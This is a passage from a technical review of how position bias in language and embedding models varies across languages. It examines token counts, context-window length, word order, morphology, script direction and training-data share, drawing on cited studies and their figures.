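Both models favoured the first article in all six languages. In German, mGTE's document vector had a similarity of 0.94 to the first article and 0.43 to the last. The size of this difference depended on the combination of model and language. In mGTE it was nearly five times as large for Korean as for English, but in jina-v3 it was almost the same for both languages. If a property of Korean made every model give less weight to later text, the difference should have been larger for Korean in both models.

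These figures come from 167 sets of three articles. The documents with five and six articles come from only 9 and 14 sets, respectively, because each set has many possible orders. With six articles, mGTE's difference between first and last was 0.14 in English and close to zero in Hindi, so the larger bias in Hindi may not hold for longer documents. jina-v3 still had a larger difference in Hindi than in English.

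#### Documents in two languages

Schuhmacher and colleagues also placed an article in one language before articles in another. For mGTE and three articles, the first-minus-last differences were:

| First article | Later articles | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| German | English | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| English | German | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| German | German | 0.51 | 0.09 |

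The model represents English articles better than German ones, which helps an English article in any position. Language also changes the strength of the position bias itself. If the language preference and the advantage of first place simply added up, the preference would cancel in documents of one language, and all-English and all-German documents would have the same difference, about 0.18, halfway between the two mixed cases. Their actual differences were 0.11 and 0.51.

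The correction removed most of the position bias but not the preference for English. When a German article came first, the later English articles were now more similar to the document's vector than the German one. The correction lowered the first article's similarity and raised that of later ones. In all-German documents, the first article's similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.68 and the last article's rose from 0.43 to 0.59.

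#### Is weaker training in a language the cause?

Embedding models give no verdicts, so they cannot resolve uncertain cases by order, but they could still represent long texts less evenly in languages with less training data. According to the study's abstract, the neglected segments come from lower-resource languages, but the results for single-language documents only partly fit this. The researchers class German and Italian as high-resource, along with English and Chinese, yet German and Italian had differences about as large as those of Korean and Hindi in mGTE, and German had the largest of all in jina-v3. The kind of training examples may matter more than the amount of text in each language. Yu and colleagues made a retriever favour the start, middle or end in seven languages by changing only its English training data.

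Cosine similarity may also have a different scale in each language. If a model gives unrelated English articles similar vectors, a document's vector will resemble all its English articles to some extent, and the difference in similarity between the first and last articles will look small. Researchers could check this by measuring how similar each document is to articles it does not contain. They would also need to run searches, because Schuhmacher and colleagues did not test whether a smaller difference in similarity makes later articles easier to find.

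## What differs between languages that could matter

A larger position bias in one language than in another does not show which property of the language is responsible. The cause could be the number of tokens a text needs, word order, word formation, the direction of the script or the language's share of the training data. Researchers have directly tested only two of these for an effect on position bias. They tested prompt length in tokens in English, and they tested word order in the models' answers. The evidence on word formation and training share comes mostly from studies of other questions, and the way computers store text largely rules out script direction.

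### The number of tokens

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and in their professional translations into the languages of India. The table gives the translation's token count divided by that of the English original.

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Urdu | Tamil | Mizo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 4.36 | 7.63 | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 3.16 | 6.11 | 1.94 |
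| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 2.37 | 3.07 | 1.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.79 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 1.66 | 1.98 | 1.81 |

The ratio depends on the tokenizer as much as on the language. One Tamil document that Kim and colleagues used came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. Languages in Latin script can also have high counts. Mizo, for example, needs nearly twice as many tokens as English. Newer tokenizers have not removed the difference between languages. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), Llama 4 uses 1.23 tokens per word in English, 1.45 in French and 2.64 in Yoruba, which also has a Latin script.

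One explanation is that tokenizers learn from text that contains little of these languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests this for Hindi, Bangla and Urdu, whose speakers may often write in English online to reach more people. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found another cause, a fixed rule that cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer learns which characters to join. The tokenizer never joins characters across a cut. Many models use a rule from GPT-2 that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, most vowels inside a word are marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode, the standard for encoding text, does not class these marks as letters. The rule therefore cuts the Nepali word *nepālī* into six pieces.

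Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. Hindi took 3.36 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.32 when the rule also accepted marks. Raising Nepali's share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95% changed its token count by only 1.7% under the letters-only rule, but by 33.9% when the rule accepted marks. Training data still matters once the rule accepts marks. DeepSeek-V3's rule accepts them, but the model uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 2.32 for GPT-4o. Regmi and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's high count to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

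A high token count in Hindi therefore results partly from a developer's choice, not only from Hindi grammar or a shortage of Hindi text. Extra tokens also do not explain every difference between languages. Kim and colleagues found their widening accuracy gap mainly in prompts with equal token counts, although their results are not broken down by position.

Researchers could vary the token count within one language by writing the same Hindi passages in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that this reduces the count to 43% of the original with Qwen2.5's tokenizer and raises it by 8% with GPT-4o's. The words and grammar stay the same, so a change in the position curve of Qwen2.5 but not of GPT-4o would suggest that token count affects the curve. The comparison would be imperfect because the models may have been trained on little formal Hindi in Latin letters.

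### Prompt length and the context window

A text that needs more tokens also fills more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six models for position bias in English at seven input lengths, from 6% of the window to all of it. The models had windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens.

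They put a few relevant sentences at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. One item states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha younger than Julie. The model had to say whether Julie is younger than Julian, which only requires finding a sentence, or whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining two. To measure the lost-in-the-middle effect, Veseli and colleagues calculated

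(accuracy at first − accuracy at middle) + (accuracy at last − accuracy at middle)

and set the result to zero unless both differences were positive.

On average, the effect was strongest in prompts that took up at most half of the window. It peaked at about 38% of the window for questions that only required finding a sentence and at about 25% for those that required reasoning. In longer prompts, the U-shape turned into a preference for late text, because accuracy fell to the level of the middle or below it when the relevant text was at the beginning but held up when it was at the end. When the prompt filled the whole window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions with the relevant text at the end and worst with it at the beginning.

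Suppose an English document takes 6,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models tested. That is about 4,800 words, at the 1.26 tokens per English word that Regmi and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5. The document fills 19% of the model's 32,000-token window, and at that length one would expect the model to use information in the middle least well. The Hindi translation takes 4.43 times as many tokens, about 26,600, and fills 83% of the window. At that length, the model should use information at the beginning least well. The model could therefore show a U-shaped bias on the English document and favor information near the end of the Hindi translation, even if it read both languages equally well.

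With Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer, the Hindi version would take about 10,700 tokens, or 34% of a window of the same size. Like the English version, it would fill less than half the window. An effect of prompt length would then look like an interaction between model and language.

This matters only for long prompts. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer and a 32,000-token window, an English prompt of about 3,600 to 7,200 tokens fills less than half the window, while its Hindi version fills more than half. Above about 7,200 tokens, the Hindi version no longer fits. With a 128,000-token window, the English prompt would need at least 14,400 tokens for its Hindi version to pass the halfway point. The tests that compared position bias across languages mostly used much shorter prompts. Even twenty passages as long as those Liu and colleagues used would come to only about 13,000 Hindi tokens, less than half of the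 smaller window.

The turning point is not at half of the window for every model. The twenty-document prompts of Liu and colleagues filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,096-token window, yet the model was still most accurate when the answer was at the start. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shape may be stronger in shorter prompts because models train mostly on short sequences. If so, the turning point would depend on the lengths of the training texts, and it could come earlier in a language with few long texts. Running their test in Hindi would show whether the turning point stays at the same share of the window.

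### Word order

English sentences usually put the subject first, then the verb, then the object. Hindi puts the verb last, and German does so in subordinate clauses. In *Position of Uncertainty* (2025), the first version of their five-language study, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues asked whether position bias pushes a model's answers toward English word order.

The researchers used the prompts with five passages and no relevance labels. A parser, a program that identifies the grammatical role of each word, found the verbs in the answers that had both a subject and an object. The researchers counted how often each order of subject, verb and object occurred. They expected that, if position bias affected word order, Hindi answers would use the English order least often when the relevant passage was in the model's preferred place, which is first for Llama and last for Qwen.

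| Share of clauses in Hindi answers with English order | Passage first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.4% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Neither model followed the prediction. Llama used the English order slightly more often when the passage came first, and Qwen used it least often when the passage was there. Wherever the passage was, Llama used that order more often than Qwen, in German and Russian too, so the clearest difference was again between the models.

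The German results are less clear. In Llama's answers, the share of clauses in English order exceeded the share with the verb last by 27 points when the relevant passage came first and by 40 points when it came last. In Qwen's answers, the difference fell from 34 points to 30. Both changes are in the predicted direction. Menschikov and colleagues attribute them to the number of complex sentences, since subordinate clauses put the verb last. But the share of complex sentences in Llama's answers fell by only 2.7 points. If each of those sentences had one subordinate clause with a subject and an object, the drop would account for about 5 of the 13 points. Tense may explain some of the rest, since the main verb comes last even in a simple sentence like "Er hat das Buch geschrieben" ("he has written the book"). The prompt also asked for short answers, so many of them may have had no complete clause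 to count.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about how a model processes its prompt. A model that has learned Hindi grammar will put the verb last whether it took the answer from the first passage or the fifth. Position bias also involves much longer distances than word order, since it concerns passages that may be thousands of tokens apart rather than neighbouring words.

A better test would change the word order of the passages. Hindi marks many grammatical roles with particles, so writers can often put the object before the subject without changing who did what. Each passage could then appear in two word orders with almost the same tokens. The layer-by-layer profiles of positional influence barely changed when researchers shuffled English words, which suggests that reordering the passages would have little effect.

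### Word formation

In English, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ only in word order. Languages with case endings can show who bit whom in the words themselves, so a model might need positional information less. Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues tested this in *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* (2024) with BERT models, each trained on one of 22 languages.

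BERT gets its information about order from vectors that it adds to the input tokens. Ghosh and colleagues set these vectors to zero, then trained the models further on five tasks and compared them with versions that kept the vectors. They measured the complexity of word formation by the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total. The ratio is higher when each word has many forms.

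Removing positional encodings reduced performance most in Chinese and Vietnamese and much less in Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish. The rank correlation between the complexity of a language's word formation and the relative loss in performance was −0.88 for finding grammatical links between words, −0.74 for recognising names and −0.49 for recognising paraphrases. The models seemed to depend less on positional encodings in languages with richer word formation.

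Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, did not find this pattern. They object that Ghosh and colleagues removed positional encodings from models that had already learned to use them. They instead trained 21 models from scratch, three for each of Basque, English, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian, Tamil and Turkish, with the same number of lines of text per language. In each language, one model had no positional encoding, one encoded each token's absolute position and one encoded the distance between tokens.

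Without encodings, the models did far worse at finding grammatical links in every language, including those with flexible word order. The encodings' importance varied more between tasks than between languages. Tatariya and colleagues also point out that rich word formation does not imply free word order. Tamil and Turkish both build words from many endings, but on a scale where higher values mean that subject and object change places more freely, Tamil scores 0.94 and Turkish 0.31. With only seven languages, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but its training design is the better one for finding out what a language requires.

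Neither study measured position bias. A model can depend heavily on word order within a sentence and still use the first and last passages equally well. It is also unclear which way an effect would go. Tatariya and colleagues note that a model might depend more on position in a language with long words, because it has to combine more pieces of each word. BERT lacks the causal mask that gives most chat models a second source of information about order.

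The five-language data of Menschikov and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether word formation changes position bias. Vietnamese words do not change form, while Russian words have many endings. Yet in prompts without labels, Llama's preference for early positions was almost equally strong in both languages on the log-odds scale. Qwen's log-odds shifts for the five languages range from −0.10 to +0.06, which could be chance. The datasets differ, but these results show no sign of an effect.

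### Script direction

Arabic, Hebrew and Urdu are written from right to left, but computers store their text in logical order, the order in which people read and type it. The first word of an Arabic sentence comes first in memory, and software places it on the right only when displaying the text. A tokenizer works on the stored text, so the first word supplies the first tokens, and the causal mask and RoPE treat those tokens as they treat the first tokens of an English prompt. Writing direction therefore gives no reason to expect a preference for the start of an English prompt to become a preference for the end of an Arabic one.

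There are two exceptions. Some programs that extract text from PDFs save it in display order, which reverses right-to-left text, and a model that reads an image of a page has to deal with the layout. Neither exception applies to ordinary text prompts, so the large Arabic position gaps that Li and colleagues found in some models need another explanation.

Regmi and colleagues found that the letters-only rule splits Arabic and Hebrew words into many pieces only when the text includes vowel marks and similar signs. Everyday writing usually omits these, so the problem is easy to miss. Tatariya and colleagues also saw no sign in their training runs that right-to-left text is especially difficult. Hebrew behaved much like English: the models for both languages failed to converge during initial training with absolute positions and did better with relative positions.

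Hindi and Urdu would make a good test of whether writing direction matters, since they share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but are written in opposite directions. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, they also need nearly the same number of tokens, at 1.57 and 1.66 times the English count. If a model had similar position curves in both languages, that would confirm that direction does not matter. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the languages also differ in formal vocabulary and amount of training text.

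### Share of the training data

A language's share of the training data has little to do with its number of speakers. Kim and colleagues list about 600 million speakers and 165,000 Wikipedia articles for Hindi, compared with 10 million speakers and 2.6 million articles for Swedish. The four languages they class as low-resource (Hindi, Tamil, Swahili and Sesotho) were all among the six with the lowest accuracy on long prompts. The difference between high- and low-resource languages was smaller in larger models.

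These results connect training share with accuracy, not with position bias. Training share could also be related to position bias if a lack of training text makes it harder for a model to find the relevant passage. For the same text, Veseli and colleagues asked one question that required finding a fact and another that required reasoning from it. Qwen2.5-32B answered the reasoning question correctly 82% of the time when it got the first question right and 38% of the time when it got it wrong. Across the models, reasoning accuracy also varied much less with position when the model had found the fact.

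A model's weakness in a language could therefore have two effects. If the model has trouble finding facts in Hindi, its position bias may grow. If it finds them but reasons poorly in Hindi, its accuracy should fall by a similar amount at every position. Asking both kinds of question in English and Hindi would help separate these effects, but would not show that a low share of training data caused either one.

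#### English inside the model

The dominance of English in the training data may also affect how models process other languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studied four open models as they wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers to see which word they would produce. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones.

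English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs and, in some models, rare for function words. When the models wrote Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared for 41% of the words with Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, and for 71% with Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English. Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal vectors to make them write about a chosen topic. Vectors derived from English sentences generally worked better than those derived from the output language. Because this experiment changes what the model writes, it is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone.

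Later work casts doubt on how much English the models use. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares several ways of identifying a model's internal language. The logit lens detected much more English than a method that compares each vector with the vectors typical of each language. The two methods often assigned different languages to the same vector, and the amount of English also depended on the model. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that such methods do not reveal a single internal language. They did not test interventions like those of Schut and colleagues, so the evidence from steering is unaffected.

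If models convert other languages into a shared, partly English form, position bias should be similar across languages. In Mistral-7B, the layers that pick out the relevant item are in the middle of the model, where English-like representations tend to appear. Those layers would then receive similar vectors for a Hindi passage and its English translation. A shared form would also fit Yu, Han and Park's finding that retrievers they trained only on English showed the same position bias in six other languages.

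The similarity may be weaker for languages with little training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in a reasoning model based on Qwen, internal vectors were closer to the English ones for high-resource languages than for low-resource languages. A model could therefore have nearly the same position curve in French as in English but a different one in Swahili. To test this, researchers could run parallel passages in many languages through one model, then check whether the languages with the least English-like vectors also have the least English-like position curves.
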